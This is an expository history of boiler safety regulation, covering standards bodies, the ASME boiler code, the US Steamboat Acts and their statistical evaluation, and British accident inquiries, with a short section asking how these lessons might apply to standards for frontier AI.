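# Industry Standards Bodies and Government Oversight, from Steam Boilers to Frontier AI

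## What standards bodies do, and how their rules differ from law

A standards body is a private or semi-public organisation that writes technical rules through committees. Its members are mostly engineers, manufacturers, insurers, buyers and officials, and its rules cover details such as the thickness of a boiler plate, the pitch of a screw thread or how a laboratory tests a fuse. Many of the best-known bodies date from the nineteenth and early twentieth centuries, when steam engines, electric wiring and lifts spread faster than legislatures could learn how these technologies failed. In Britain and the United States, private engineers and insurers came to write most of the technical rules and do much of the checking, while governments investigated accidents, made some of the rules compulsory and punished people who broke them.

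Steam boilers were that system's first large task. A boiler is a closed metal vessel that holds water and steam under pressure. If the metal fails, the contents expand at once and can throw the pieces into the next street. In Britain, nearly 500 boilers exploded in the 1860s, killing more than 700 people.

### One boiler in Massachusetts

When a factory in Massachusetts buys a new steam boiler today, the maker builds it to a standard, the Boiler and Pressure Vessel Code of the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME). The code has rules for materials, design, fabrication, examination, inspection and stamping, according to the National Board of Boiler and Pressure Vessel Inspectors' *The National Board & ASME Guide* (2026). The international standards bodies ISO and IEC define a standard as a document "established by consensus and approved by a recognized body" that gives rules or guidelines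 for common and repeated use. Roberts and Ziosi use this definition in *Can we standardise the frontier of AI?* but note that scholars do not agree on one. A trade dictionary from the Organization of American States (OAS) adds that compliance is not mandatory. A maker who ignores a standard breaks no law unless a statute or contract makes the standard binding.

Under the Massachusetts legislature's *Duties of board of boiler rules*, a section of the state's boiler statute, a public board either writes its own rules or adopts those of "a recognized engineering organization". The rules have the force of law once the state fire marshal has filed them with the state secretary. Lawyers call it incorporation by reference when a law adopts a private standard by naming it instead of copying out its text. Adoption may leave the technical content unchanged, but it changes the consequence of ignoring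 it. Legal requirements also vary by place. A maker can follow one ASME code for customers everywhere, but each boiler must also meet the law of the state or province where it ends up, as the National Board of Boiler and Pressure Vessel Inspectors points out.

An inspection is an examination of a particular boiler. The General Court's *Annual inspection; extension of time; first inspection* requires one at least once a year, inside and out, for most steam boilers, and allows the board to postpone it by up to six months. Under the section on *Persons authorized to inspect boilers*, the inspector may work for the state or for an insurance company. Testing is narrower than inspection, which involves judgement. A tester follows a set procedure to measure some characteristic, for instance by filling the boiler with water and raising the pressure to see whether it holds. According to *ABC's of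 Conformity Assessment* (Carnahan and Phelps, 2018), a primer from the US standards agency NIST, an inspection generally proves something only about the items the inspector looked at, or the batch they came from.

If the boiler passes inspection, the insurer reports this to the Massachusetts department, which issues a certificate for a fee (*Submission of information of boiler inspection by insurance company to department*, 2018). The owner may not run the boiler until the certificate hangs where people in the boiler room can read it (*Necessity of inspection; issuance, display and accessibility of certificate*). Certification in general is only a third party's statement that a product or organisation meets a standard, but the Massachusetts certificate is also a permit.

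ASME authorises manufacturers to stamp its mark on boilers built and inspected under the code, but it says that it does not "approve" or "certify" any individual item. Before authorising a manufacturer, a team reads the firm's quality manual and then watches the firm follow it, on real jobs where possible. This review resembles what other industries call an audit, in which an outsider uses non-public information to check a company's claims and practices against a standard. An audit differs from an inspection in that it mainly examines the organisation that makes or runs a machine, not the machine itself.

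Accreditation is a way to check the organizations that carry out inspections. Massachusetts accepts an insurance company as an inspection agency only if the company holds a certificate of accreditation or acceptance from the National Board, and the insurer's inspectors of working boilers also need a certificate of competency from the state. The National Board is a private non-profit, but its members are the chief boiler inspectors of American states and cities and Canadian provinces. So public officials, acting through a private body, approve private insurers to do inspections that the state requires.

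ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020) classifies checks by who performs them: the supplier (first party), someone with a user's interest (second party), or someone independent of the supplier and without a user's interest (third party). A boiler insurer does not fit neatly into these categories. It neither builds nor runs the boiler, but it earns premiums from the owner and loses money if the boiler bursts. Whether that financial stake makes it a better or worse inspector is partly an empirical question.

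### What makes a standard a consensus standard

A private committee's text can become law, so it matters how the committee works. The usual American test is in Circular A-119, which the White House's budget office revised in 2016 (OMB, 2020). The process must be open to interested parties on equal terms and balanced, with "no single interest dominating the decision-making". Participants need notice of meetings, time to study drafts and a fair way to resolve conflicting views, and anyone with a procedural complaint must be able to appeal. Consensus means general agreement but not necessarily unanimity, so the committee must consider objections but may then overrule them.

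These rules are meant to prevent capture, in which a rule-maker comes to serve the interests of the people it is meant to constrain. But they only govern procedure, so a committee can satisfy all of them and still write a weak standard, particularly if the only people who can afford to attend work for the manufacturers. OMB partly acknowledges this when it tells agencies to look at fees and other barriers that keep out small firms and public interest groups.

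The same circular directs federal agencies to use consensus standards instead of writing their own, except where that would conflict with law or be impractical, and lets each agency decide whether an exception applies. Its definition of a standard excludes codes of ethics and professional standards of personal conduct. An engineer's promise to put public safety first is therefore not a standard under the circular, even if the society that publishes it also publishes rules about safety valves.

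Standards also differ in how much they specify. Carnahan and Phelps illustrate this with a water pipe. A performance standard states the pressure the pipe must withstand and how to test for it, and leaves the choice of material to the maker. A design standard might require copper of a given gauge and diameter, which rules out a better design in stainless steel. US policy prefers performance standards where they are feasible. But a performance standard needs a test that predicts how the product will behave in use, and for a new technology that test may not exist yet.

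### Making parts fit, and preventing harm

Some standards exist so that parts made by different firms will fit together. Screw threads and pipe sizes are the classic cases. These standards spread largely through self-interest, because a firm that cuts an odd thread loses every customer whose fittings do not match. Once most of the trade has settled on one thread, each firm does best by using it too, without an inspector to enforce it. Firms may argue for years over whose thread should become the standard, but they rarely dispute the need for one. Roberts and Ziosi give the example of railways, where no train can use a route built with two different gauges.

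A standard that prevents harm has no such pull, because much of the harm falls on other people. Suppose, with invented figures, that a stronger shell adds $100 to the price of a boiler and cuts the expected cost of explosions over its life by $300. Counting everyone's losses, the stronger shell is plainly worth buying. But if three quarters of the loss would fall on workers and neighbours, the owner saves only $75 by spending $100, and buys the weaker boiler. In general, an owner who looks only at money pays for the safer design when

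*c* < *s* × *B*

where *c* is the extra cost, *B* is the reduction in expected loss and *s* is the share of that loss that lands on the owner. Lawsuits and insurance premiums push *s* up. A fine, or a state that refuses the certificate, adds a cost to the cheaper choice. Economists call the part of the loss that lands on others an externality, and Roberts and Ziosi conclude that standards of this kind typically need regulatory, reputational or commercial pressure behind them.

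ASME's early history fits the pattern. The society first met in 1880, issued a code for conducting boiler trials in 1884, and published a standard for pipe threads in 1887 without waiting for government action. Its safety code for building boilers came out only in 1914. By ASME's account, that code followed laws in Massachusetts and then Ohio, prompted by explosions in two Massachusetts shoe factories. One society's publication list is limited evidence, and the safety code may also have come later because engineers in the 1880s knew less about why boilers failed.

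Self-interest can lead some buyers to adopt a safety measure if it comes with something else they want. In 1854, engineers and mill owners met in Manchester to find ways to prevent boiler explosions. They included Joseph Whitworth, after whom the British screw thread is named. The association they formed offered members regular safety inspections and, during the same visits, advice on burning less coal.

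### The mixed system in six steps

Put in logical order, the work of making boilers safer had six steps.

1. Find the cause of the failures. In the 1830s the Franklin Institute, a private society in Philadelphia, ran experiments on bursting boilers, and the US Treasury helped to pay for them. Governments also held inquiries after accidents.
2. Write a rule. Private engineers did most of this, though Massachusetts wrote boiler rules of its own before ASME had a code to offer.
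3. Give the rule legal force. Only governments could do this. Most US and Canadian jurisdictions have by now adopted the National Board's code on inspection and repair into law, by the board's own account.
4. Check machines against the rule. Private and public inspectors shared the work, and insurers did a great deal of it.
5. Make firms comply. Insurers could refuse cover or cancel it. Governments could forbid the owner to run the boiler at all, and the Massachusetts General Court's *Inspection of Boilers, Air Tanks, Etc* has separate sections on tampering with safety valves, keeping inspectors off the premises and other violations. A public authority that can step in with its own rules or penalties when private bodies fail is a government backstop.
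6. Revise the rule as machines and knowledge change. The private committee rewrites its standard, and the government then has to decide whether the law follows.

The last step causes more trouble than one might expect. According to a synopsis by the National Board, Alabama's boiler rules name the 2017 edition of the ASME code but the "current edition" of the National Board's inspection code. Naming a specific edition keeps officials in control, but the law falls out of date until they act. Adopting whatever edition is current avoids that problem but lets a private committee change the law without the state's approval.

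The steps did not happen in the order listed, either. The Manchester inspectors were examining boilers about sixty years before ASME published its code, and Massachusetts made rules compulsory before the engineers had agreed on national ones. Each step could start with whatever the others had produced so far, even if it was poor, and improve later.

The main organisations appeared over roughly a century.

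| Year | Body | What it was | Main work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1824 | Franklin Institute | Scientific society, Philadelphia | Experiments on why boilers burst |
| 1855 | Manchester Steam Users' Association | Association of engineers and mill owners | Inspecting members' boilers |
| 1866 | Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company | Insurer, Connecticut | Inspecting the boilers it insured |
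| 1880 | ASME | US engineers' society | Writing the boiler code and other engineering standards |
| 1894 | Underwriters Laboratories | US laboratory with fire insurers' backing | Testing electrical and fire equipment |
| 1896 | National Fire Protection Association (NFPA) | US association that fire insurers began | Writing fire and electrical codes |
| 1898 | American Society for Testing Materials (ASTM) | US society of makers, buyers and engineers | Writing specifications and tests for steel and other materials |
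| 1901 | British Engineering Standards Association (under this name from 1918) | Joint body of British engineering institutions | Writing national engineering standards |
| 1901 | National Bureau of Standards | US federal agency | Measurement, testing and research |
| 1918 | American Engineering Standards Committee | Joint committee of US engineering societies, with government departments | Approving and coordinating other bodies' standards |

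Of the ten bodies, only the National Bureau of Standards was a government agency. Insurers or boiler users, who stood to pay for accidents, set up or backed four others: the Manchester association, Hartford, Underwriters Laboratories and the NFPA.

### Frontier AI and the question of transfer

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and the companies that build them. As the technology improves, a frontier model may become ordinary within a year.

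The question is whether the boiler arrangement, in which private bodies write the rules and check compliance while government makes compliance compulsory, could make frontier AI safer, and which of the six steps would fail if someone tried it. People in AI policy have been drawing on the precedent for some years. In 2022 CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, and the Center for a New American Security ran workshops on how other industries had developed standards. One finding was that testing and re-approval must account for how AI systems change over time. A boiler mostly just wears between annual inspections, but a developer can update a language model many times in that period.

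The incentives for AI standards look more like those for the safety code than those for the pipe thread. Roberts and Ziosi found little demand for standards that make different companies' models work together, and much effort on standards meant to make AI safer or more ethical, which seldom spread without help. After 50 interviews with people who write or use AI standards, they argue that the traditional bodies should stick to well-established problems and work in partnership with newer, faster institutions, which would handle "leading-edge" technical specifications. They chose bias in large language models as their case study partly because it is a relatively mature policy area, and they do not claim that the case generalises. For dangers that nobody has yet learned to measure, the first of the six steps may be the hardest.

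## Research and accident reports: finding out why boilers burst

In the United States, the search for the causes of boiler explosions began with steamboats. The first deadly steamboat explosion happened aboard the *Washington* on the Ohio River in 1816. Over the next three decades, 185 steamboats blew up on the western rivers (the Mississippi, the Ohio and their tributaries) and 45 in the rest of the country, according to *The Future Of An Explosion* in Invention & Technology.

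Most of the explosions happened at or near a dock. Langlois, Denault and Kimenyi (1994), in *Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power Redux*, trace this to the pumps that fed water to the boilers. The pumps ran off the main drive shaft, so they stopped when the boat stopped, but the crew kept the fires going to have steam ready for departure. The water level fell, and the fire weakened the metal no longer covered by water. Rivermen knew that explosions were associated with low water but did not know why.

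People had several theories about why boilers burst. According to one, the water broke up into hydrogen and oxygen inside the boiler, and the hydrogen exploded. According to another, fresh water entering an overheated boiler flashed into steam and burst the shell. Many western steamboat men also believed that only a sudden jump in pressure could burst a boiler. These beliefs could affect how people ran boilers. For example, an engineer who accepted the flash-steam theory had a reason not to pump water into a boiler that was running dry.

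### The Franklin Institute's experiments

The Franklin Institute began studying why boilers burst in May 1830. It had just spent heavily on experiments with water power, so its committee planned only to send out questionnaires and look for patterns in the answers. The Institute's *Explosions of Steam Boilers* includes several letters from New Albany, Indiana, on the Ohio River.

After a boiler on the *Helen McGregor* exploded near Memphis in February 1830 and killed about 60 people, the House of Representatives told the Treasury Secretary, Samuel Ingham, to investigate. Ingham hired two men, but steamboat owners and officers refused to help them. In August he read about the institute's inquiry in a newspaper and offered money. Alexander Dallas Bache, a scientist on the institute's committee, drew up a list of experiments that would cost about $1,500, and Ingham told him to go ahead. Langlois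 and colleagues note that historians consider this the first federal grant for scientific research.

The experimenters built two small boilers. One was a glass cylinder 14 inches long and 8 inches across, with brass ends. The other was iron, three feet long and a foot across, and sat inside a brick furnace. Both had thermometers for the steam and the water, and a gauge that let the experimenters compare the indicated water level with the true one.

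They found that water did not break up into hydrogen and oxygen inside a boiler. When they injected water into hot, unsaturated steam, the pressure fell, and more water made it fall further, the opposite of what the flash-steam theory predicted. To test the belief about sudden pressure, they burst boilers in an abandoned quarry outside Philadelphia and found that a slow build-up of steam was as deadly as a quick one. They also found that repeated heating and cooling tended to weaken metal that no water touched, which fits the pattern of explosions at the dock.

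Some of the work concerned safety devices. An engineer usually judged the water level by opening gauge cocks, taps at different heights on the boiler, and seeing whether water or steam came out. The institute reported that these were inadequate. French law required steamboats to carry fusible alloys, metals meant to melt at a set temperature and so sound an alarm or let steam escape. The experimenters found that steam pressure could squeeze some ingredients out of the alloy, leaving it less reliable. Bache's remedy was to enclose the alloy in a metal tube that let heat through but shielded it from the pressure.

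A second group, under the chemist Walter Johnson, tested the strength of boiler materials. Nobody in the United States had done this before, so Johnson designed his own machine to measure how cast iron, wrought iron, cast steel and copper behaved at high temperatures. The programme took almost seven years. In its general report, the institute recommended an inspection system, minimum standards for safety devices and crews, and penalties for people who broke the rules. It also gave guidelines for arranging valves and gauges, and agreed with the common view that careless or incompetent engineers caused many explosions.

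The findings spread slowly. The Treasury sent the first report to the House in 1836, as a *Letter from the Secretary of the Treasury transmitting a report*. The printers made only 500 copies, apart from instalments in the institute's journal, and few people on the rivers knew of the work. In 1849 the Commissioner of Patents, Edmund Burke, issued 10,000 copies of a new report with long abstracts of the experiments.

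Engineers did not always want to read about explosions, even when a text was cheap and easy to get. Bernhardt (2008), in *The Practical Engineers' Rebellion*, quotes a captain who watched the steamboat *Knoxville* blow up at New Orleans in December 1850. The captain said that a boy had offered the boat's engineer a pamphlet on explosions that day, and the engineer had replied that he understood his business. As late as March 1872, a trade magazine in the online collection *Boiler Explosions* was still arguing against a theory that electricity caused boiler explosions.

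### The Steamboat Acts of 1838 and 1852

The institute's recommendations did not persuade Congress to act at once. The Senate passed a bill in early 1838, but the House held back until the steamboat *Moselle* exploded near Cincinnati on 25 April. Langlois and colleagues give the death toll as 151, while *Blood and Steam* (White, 2019) gives 81. Congress passed its first steamboat safety law that July and replaced much of this system with an amending act on 30 August 1852.

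| Question | 1838 act | 1852 act |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose the inspectors? | A federal district judge, when an owner or master applied | The customs collector, the district judge and a supervising inspector, subject to the Treasury Secretary's approval |
| Who paid them? | The owner, $5 to each inspector per inspection | The Treasury, $200 to $2,000 a year depending on the district |
| How often did they inspect boilers? | Every six months | Before first use and then yearly, with extra checks as boats came and went |
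| What pressure test did they apply? | None | Water pressure at one and a half times the working pressure, for high-pressure boilers |
| What was the maximum working pressure? | None | 110 pounds per square inch for a new boiler 42 inches across with quarter-inch plates |
| Who could work as an engineer? | Anyone the owner considered "experienced and skilful" | Only people whom the inspectors had examined and licensed, for a year at a time |
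| What about safety valves? | The crew had to open the valve when the boat stopped | Inspectors could put one valve out of the crew's reach, and overloading a valve became a crime |
| Which boats did it cover? | Steam vessels generally | Passenger steamers, except ferries, tugs and small canal boats |

The 1838 inspectors' only pay for the work was the owners' fees, and the act gave them no criteria for judging a boiler. An inspector had to state whether he thought the boiler was sound, and the owner had to give the certificate to the customs collector, but the act did not require the collector to refuse a licence if the opinion was unfavourable. Langlois and colleagues describe the inspections as often perfunctory when they were not fraudulent, and add that even a careful visual inspection was close to useless without a pressure test. Some legislators evidently distrusted the inspectors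 too, because a bill in the Papers of Abraham Lincoln would have required inspections to take place in front of two disinterested witnesses.

The act made fatal negligence by the crew manslaughter, punishable by up to ten years' hard labour. In a lawsuit, it treated the explosion as evidence of negligence unless the owner could show otherwise. Few victims sued, partly because many owners had too little money to be worth suing. The government collected some fines. Betts, a federal district judge, ordered a $500 penalty over a ferry that had run without an inspection or licence. But that punished the owner for skipping the inspection, and even a worthless inspection would have satisfied the same clause.

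A paper printed for the U.S. Congress soon afterwards conceded that the act had helped "in some degree". It also reported 41 accidents on the western waters in 1839 and about 200 deaths in the previous year, more than the earlier average.

Under the 1852 act, owners still paid $20 to $35 a year for inspection, but the money went to customs and did not depend on the result. An inspector who took any other fee lost his post and could go to prison. If one board of inspectors refused a boat, no other board could inspect it until the owner had fixed the faults, so owners could not simply look for a more lenient board. The president appointed nine supervising inspectors to oversee the local boards.

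The pressure rule depended on a boiler's dimensions as well as its condition. In a thin cylinder, the stress in the metal around the circumference is roughly

stress = *p* × *d* / (2 × *t*)

where *p* is the steam pressure, *d* the diameter and *t* the thickness of the plate. For the boiler named in the act this comes to 110 × 42 / (2 × 0.25), or about 9,240 pounds per square inch of iron. A wider boiler with the same plates has to run at a lower pressure to keep the stress the same, and the act told inspectors to rate other boilers by comparing their strength with this one. For low-pressure boilers, the working pressure could be at most three quarters of the test pressure.

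The pressure limit changed how the boats ran. In *The New Steamboat Law at the West*, a letter from Louisville in November 1852, Campbell wrote that crews who did not want to lose a race had been hanging extra weights on the valves. He expected many of the fastest boats to slow down. He also wrote that many engineers objected to the law, mainly "because the law objects to them".

It is unclear whether the 1852 act removed the rule that treated an explosion as evidence of negligence. Langlois and colleagues write that Congress removed it at the owners' urging, but the act does not mention the rule. The act repeals only those parts of earlier laws that conflict with it, and makes owners liable for damage from known defects or from neglect of its requirements.

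### From laboratory finding to boiler fitting

The institute had criticised the gauges, tested fusible alloys and raised doubts about the quality of wrought iron. The 1852 act dealt with all three. It required a water gauge and a steam gauge as well as the old gauge cocks. It also required fusible metal on the flues of high-pressure boilers and a stamp on every iron plate giving its maker and quality.

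Use of the gauges spread. Inventors patented almost no steam gauges before 1850 but about 30 in the following decade, and Langlois and colleagues accept that the act sped up their adoption. They also point out that glass water gauges had only just become practical, because makers had learned to produce glass that steam did not cloud. Research had identified the problem, but the remedy also depended on this new glass.

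Fusible alloys were less successful. Cadwallader Evans, an inventor in Pittsburgh, drew on the same research and by 1850 had perfected a "safety guard", which used fusible metal to warn the engineer when a boiler became dangerous. After the 1852 act the Treasury promoted the device heavily, and by 1855 it was on hundreds of steamboats. Officials wanted a safeguard that worked even if the engineer was drunk or incompetent. The engineers thought it took control of the machinery away from them, and called it a "humbug". Bernhardt, who reconstructed the dispute from Treasury correspondence, concludes that the guard apparently did not work well. Chemists spent years trying to make an accurate alloy for it. By the early 1860s the engineers' resistance had ended its use. The experiments with enclosed alloys had been sound, but they had not covered years of use in hot, dirty boilers run by crews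 who opposed the device.

### Did the 1852 law reduce explosions?

The best-known account of these laws is the historian John G. Burke's 1966 article *Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power*. Langlois and colleagues summarise it as arguing that leaving steamboats unregulated had failed, and that public anger and the work of scientists and engineers gradually overcame the belief that owners' self-interest would keep passengers safe. Another historian, Louis Hunter, estimated that about 3,270 people died nationwide between 1816 and 1848.

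Langlois and colleagues objected that a count of deaths does not measure how dangerous travel was, because traffic was growing quickly. They calculated yearly rates from a corrected list of explosions on the western rivers, taken from Denault's doctoral dissertation, and estimates of the miles that passengers and crew travelled. The table averages these rates within each of five periods and converts them to rates per billion person-miles.

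| Years | Explosions per billion person-miles | Deaths per billion person-miles |
|---|---|---|
| 1825–32 | 43 | 303 |
| 1833–38 | 23 | 263 |
| 1839–45 | 10 | 78 |
| 1846–52 | 8 | 98 |
| 1853–60 | 2 | 28 |

Explosions per mile had fallen by about four fifths before the 1852 law took effect. Burke's picture is still easy to understand, because newspaper readers would have seen no improvement. Multiplying the rates by the mileage gives 14 explosions in 1838 and 16 in 1852, while travel had more than tripled. Deaths per mile were also slightly higher in 1846–52 than in the previous seven years, so progress was less steady than the explosion figures suggest.

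To separate the law's effect from the trend, the study fitted an equation to the 36 yearly figures:

ln *E* = *a* + *b* × year + *c* × ln(age) + *d* × ln(load) + *r* × *R*

Here *E* is the explosion rate, *age* is the average age of the fleet, *load* is a measure of how many people each boat carried, and *R* is 0 up to 1852 and 1 from 1853. The estimate of *r* was −1.049, which means about 65% fewer explosions than the other factors would predict. For deaths the estimate was −1.755, or about 83% fewer. Both results were significant at the 1% level. The yearly trend was also significant, with explosions falling by about 16% a year if age and load stayed the same. Heavier loads went with more explosions, which offset part of that fall. The fleet's age made no significant difference.

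The study checked its result with a Poisson model, which suits counts of rare events, and again found a significant reduction after 1852. It also tested false dates for the law. The effect was not significant with 1848 or 1850, and with 1854 or 1856 it was significant, but less strongly than with the true date. A Chow test, which checks whether one equation can fit both periods, also indicated a change. The paper reports a test statistic of 5.31 against a threshold of 2.71. Its printed residuals give about 3.9, so there seems to be an arithmetic slip, but the corrected figure is still above the threshold.

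The paper then uses the equation from the years before the law to project what would have happened without it. The projected rate was 9.5 explosions per billion person-miles in 1853 and 3.7 in 1860, against an actual rate of 2.2 in both years. Over the eight years, this is about 130 projected explosions against 47 actual ones. If the projected decline had continued at the same pace, the rivers would have reached the actual 1853 rate in about 1864 without the law. On these figures, the law brought roughly a decade of improvement forward to its first year, which is a large effect even though much of the long-run decline had other causes.

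Langlois and colleagues found no significant effect from the first law, passed in 1838. Unfortunately, they did not print those estimates, which some readers would want to see because the raw explosion rate fell by more than half between 1833–38 and 1839–45. The law's commonly cited weaknesses are a good reason to doubt that it caused the fall.

They also suggest, on weaker evidence, that federal research may have done more for safety than federal rules. The equation has no measure of research, and its time trend absorbs everything that changed gradually, including better pumps, stronger boiler heads, more experienced crews, and a shift towards boats with a single owner, who had more reason to supervise the crew. The "doctor pump", which kept feeding water while a boat stood at the dock, spread in the years just before 1852. If the 10,000 copies of 1849 had made a large and immediate difference,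 the test with 1850 as the starting date might have detected it. The 1852 act also put several of the institute's recommendations into effect, so the measured benefit of the law probably includes some of the benefit of the research. The paper is a first draft, and it cannot show which of the law's requirements mattered most, because nearly all of them were introduced together.

The law's supporters made much stronger claims. In August 1853 a man who had lobbied for it, signing himself "An Engineer", wrote in *Scientific American*'s "The New Steamboat Law" that not one passenger had died on the Mississippi and its tributaries since 1 January, against more than 500 people in the same months of 1852. He compared passengers in one year with all persons in the other, and he may have included fires and collisions. The figures of Langlois and colleagues imply that explosions on the western rivers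 killed about 238 people in the whole of 1852 and 10 in the whole of 1853. Deaths did fall, as he claimed, but 1853 was an unusually good year, and in 1854 the toll rose to about 114.

### Compulsory reports and public inquiries

The Franklin Institute had studied explosions in general, but to learn from each new one, somebody had to report it and somebody had to look at the wreckage. The 1852 act made a start by requiring licensed engineers and pilots to tell the inspectors about serious accidents at the earliest opportunity or lose their licences. The supervising inspectors had to collect evidence on the causes of explosions, and the Treasury Secretary had to report it to Congress with proposals for new rules. But the person who knew most about the cause could have the strongest reason to hide it, because an engineer who let the water run low could face six to eighteen months in prison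 if the boiler then exploded.

British government railway inspectors were already publishing illustrated reports on locomotive boiler explosions when the engineer Edward Marten began to gather evidence. He followed the Franklin Institute's example and collected every record he could find. In *Records of Steam Boiler Explosions*, he praised the inspectors' information. Private boiler inspection associations had published many more records, but they left out place names, so he could not always tell which explosion a record described.

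Whether a report on a factory boiler explosion was published could depend on someone asking. In May 1882 an MP asked the Home Secretary whether an official had investigated an explosion near Dudley that February, and whether the government would print his report. The Home Secretary replied that the report had arrived that day, according to Hansard, the record of parliamentary debates.

Parliament passed the *Boiler Explosions Act* in 1882. The owner or user of a boiler that exploded had 24 hours to notify the Board of Trade, the government department responsible, or face a fine of up to £20. They had to report the number of dead and injured, the working pressure, the part that had failed, and the name of any society that had last inspected or insured the boiler. The society's name allowed officials to notice if boilers inspected by the same body kept exploding.

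The Board of Trade could then appoint independent engineers to make a preliminary inquiry. For a formal investigation, it set up a court of at least two commissioners, including a practical boiler engineer and a lawyer, who sat in public near the site. They could enter buildings, summon witnesses, demand documents and take evidence on oath. The Board had to publish the reports of both kinds of inquiry. The act at first excluded boilers in homes, in mines, in the Crown's service and on certified steamships, but an 1890 amendment extended it to explosions aboard British ships.

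The act worked by providing information and, to some extent, by assigning blame. It set no rules for building boilers and did not require inspections, but a court could order anyone it had summoned to pay the costs of the inquiry. Moggridge, an assistant secretary at the Board, recorded that in one batch of four formal investigations, the courts found people to blame in three and ordered them to pay £780 in all. By then the Board had numbered more than 2,250 reports. The National Archives hold a series of the papers from 1882 to 1924.

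American railways show how much accident rates depend on what the authorities count. Langlois and colleagues compare railways with steamboats using national accident figures for 1900 from the Interstate Commerce Commission, the federal railway regulator. Railway passengers died at a rate of 0.057 per million passenger-miles, lower than the steamboat explosion rate before 1852. But that figure excludes railway employees, and ten times as many employees as passengers died.

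## Writing standards by committee: the boiler code

An inquiry could explain why a boiler had burst, but makers also needed rules for how thick to make the plates and how to join them. In the United States, the best-known rules came from a committee that ASME appointed in 1911, after the two shoe-factory explosions in Massachusetts.

### Brockton and Lynn

Fifty-eight people died after a boiler exploded at the R. B. Grover shoe factory in Brockton shortly before eight in the morning on 20 March 1905. Part of the building collapsed at once, breaking the sprinkler pipes and disabling the sprinklers, and fire soon destroyed the rest.

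The most detailed early account is The Locomotive's *The Brockton Boiler Explosion* (1905). The magazine belonged to the Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company, whose own inspector had examined the boiler on 28 December 1904 and found nothing wrong. The factory lit the boiler again on 19 March, and it exploded the next day. The boiler's fusible plug, a device required by Massachusetts law that melts if the water falls too far, was intact. This suggests that the explosion was not caused by low water, which people often blamed for such accidents.

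The fault was probably in a seam. The boiler was a cylinder 72 inches across, with plates three eighths of an inch thick. Its maker had used lap seams, in which the edge of one plate overlaps the next and rivets hold them together. A shell built this way is not quite round at the seam, so the metal there bends a little whenever the pressure rises. This bending can start a crack where the two plates touch, and the crack can grow deep into the metal before anyone can see it or any steam leaks out.

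Hartford had an interest in showing that its inspector could not have found the crack. But at the inquest, two state inspectors and three insurance company inspectors testified that no known test would have revealed one. The district attorney found nobody criminally responsible but put the moral blame on "the man who devised this particular type of boiler".

Accounts disagree about the date of the explosion and the number of people injured. Two ASME histories date it to 10 March, but The Locomotive's account, published the following month, supports the 20th. The Locomotive reported 117 injured, while the City of Brockton's *The Grover Disaster* (2018) gives 150, as does a centenary article in the same issue of the National Board Bulletin as *South Carolina Boiler Safety Act* (2005). These two accounts share whole phrases, so they probably rely on a single count. The figure of 117 is better,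 although it covers only the part of the factory that collapsed, and 150 may include people hurt elsewhere.

The second explosion came on 6 December 1906 at the P. J. Harney shoe factory in Lynn. The fire spread to other factories and nearby houses. Only about 50 of roughly 600 workers had arrived, and nearly all of them escaped, according to The Boston Globe's *Nearly a Holocaust in Lynn* (1906). A state building inspector suspected a defective seam, as at Brockton.

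The Lynn boiler was insured, so Massachusetts had left its inspection to the insurer. A deputy of the state police told the newspaper that his department should inspect every boiler, because insurance companies did not have to pay for loss of life. In effect, he argued that insurers bore too little of the possible loss. But state inspectors had just testified that they could not have found the Brockton crack either, and if nobody could detect such a defect, boilers needed a different seam.

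### The Massachusetts Board of Boiler Rules

Hartford had already drawn up voluntary boiler standards in 1888, and the American Boiler Manufacturers Association adopted them the next year as its Uniform Steam Boiler Specifications, according to Brennan's *One Code, One Inspector, One Stamp, One Hundred Years*. The Brockton boiler dated from 1891, so a maker could evidently still sell a large boiler with lap seams two years after the association adopted the standards.

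Accounts differ on who created the Massachusetts Board of Boiler Rules. ASME's *The True Harnessing of Steam* credits the society with assembling the five-person board in 1906, while the National Board Bulletin credits the state, after two years of legislative work. The state's records fit the second account. They include the Massachusetts Senate's *An Act To Provide For Better Protection Of Stationary Boilers Against Explosion* (1907), a bill from the session after the Lynn explosion. The legislature created the board as a public body in chapter 465 of the acts of 1907 and followed it with the Massachusetts General Court's *An Act Relative To The Operation And Inspection Of Steam Boilers* (1908).

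The board's first rules were short. They limited cast-iron boilers to 25 pounds per square inch (psi) and gave requirements for plugs and rivets. Today, under the Massachusetts General Court's *Board of boiler rules*, a state inspector chairs the board. The other four members are one representative each of boiler users, manufacturers and insurers, and an operating engineer, who runs boilers and is likely to be standing near one if it bursts.

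### Who wrote the ASME code

Edward Meier, ASME's president in 1911, proposed a code for the whole country. He was also president of the Heine Boiler Company and active in the manufacturers' association, as ASME notes in its history of the code. Boiler makers had a commercial reason to want one set of rules, because they sold across state lines and other states might copy Massachusetts but vary its rules. John A. Stevens, the consulting engineer who chaired the new committee, had served on the Massachusetts board.

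ASME appointed the committee on 15 September 1911. Its final report, which the California Industrial Accident Commission reprinted in its *Tentative Boiler Safety Orders* (1916), names eight members and 17 advisers. The table sorts them by interest. The report lists four of the advisers under a type of boiler, and the table counts these four as makers, which is a reasonable guess.

| Interest | Committee | Advisers |
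|---|---|---|
| Boiler makers and their associations | 3 | 8 |
| Steel producers | 1 | 0 |
| Insurers | 1 | 1 |
| Engineering professors | 2 | 1 |
| Consulting engineers | 1 | 1 |
| ASME's railway subcommittee | 0 | 4 |
| Boiler users | 0 | 2 |
| Operating engineers, unions and public inspectors | 0 | 0 |

Half the committee worked for firms that made boilers or the steel for them. Those people knew the most about plates and rivets, and they also had to follow the rules. No member represented the men who tended boilers. In 1916, by contrast, California's public safety commission set up a committee in San Francisco to draft boiler orders, and three of its ten seats went to unions, two for operating engineers and one for boilermakers and shipfitters.

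### Answering the objections

Some engineers and company officials told ASME that the code was too complicated or too much like regulation, and some boiler makers opposed limits on steam pressure. On 16 September 1914, the committee met with associations of steel makers, boiler makers and threshing-machine makers, and with leading manufacturers of water-tube boilers. The participants offered further changes afterwards. Makers of boiler tubes approved their specification on 25 September, and by 9 October the participants had approved a modified specification for boiler steel. All the advisers eventually endorsed the full set of rules.

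The committee acknowledged the compromise in its covering letter, which gave safe boilers as the primary object but added that the rules would not cause "undue hardship by departing too widely from present practice". Much of that hardship would have fallen on people who already owned boilers, so the code had a separate, more lenient part for them. They could keep old lap-seam boilers, often at reduced pressure. In California's version, the required safety margin normally rose every five years once a boiler was 20 years old, so the owner could keep using it but only at lower and lower pressure.

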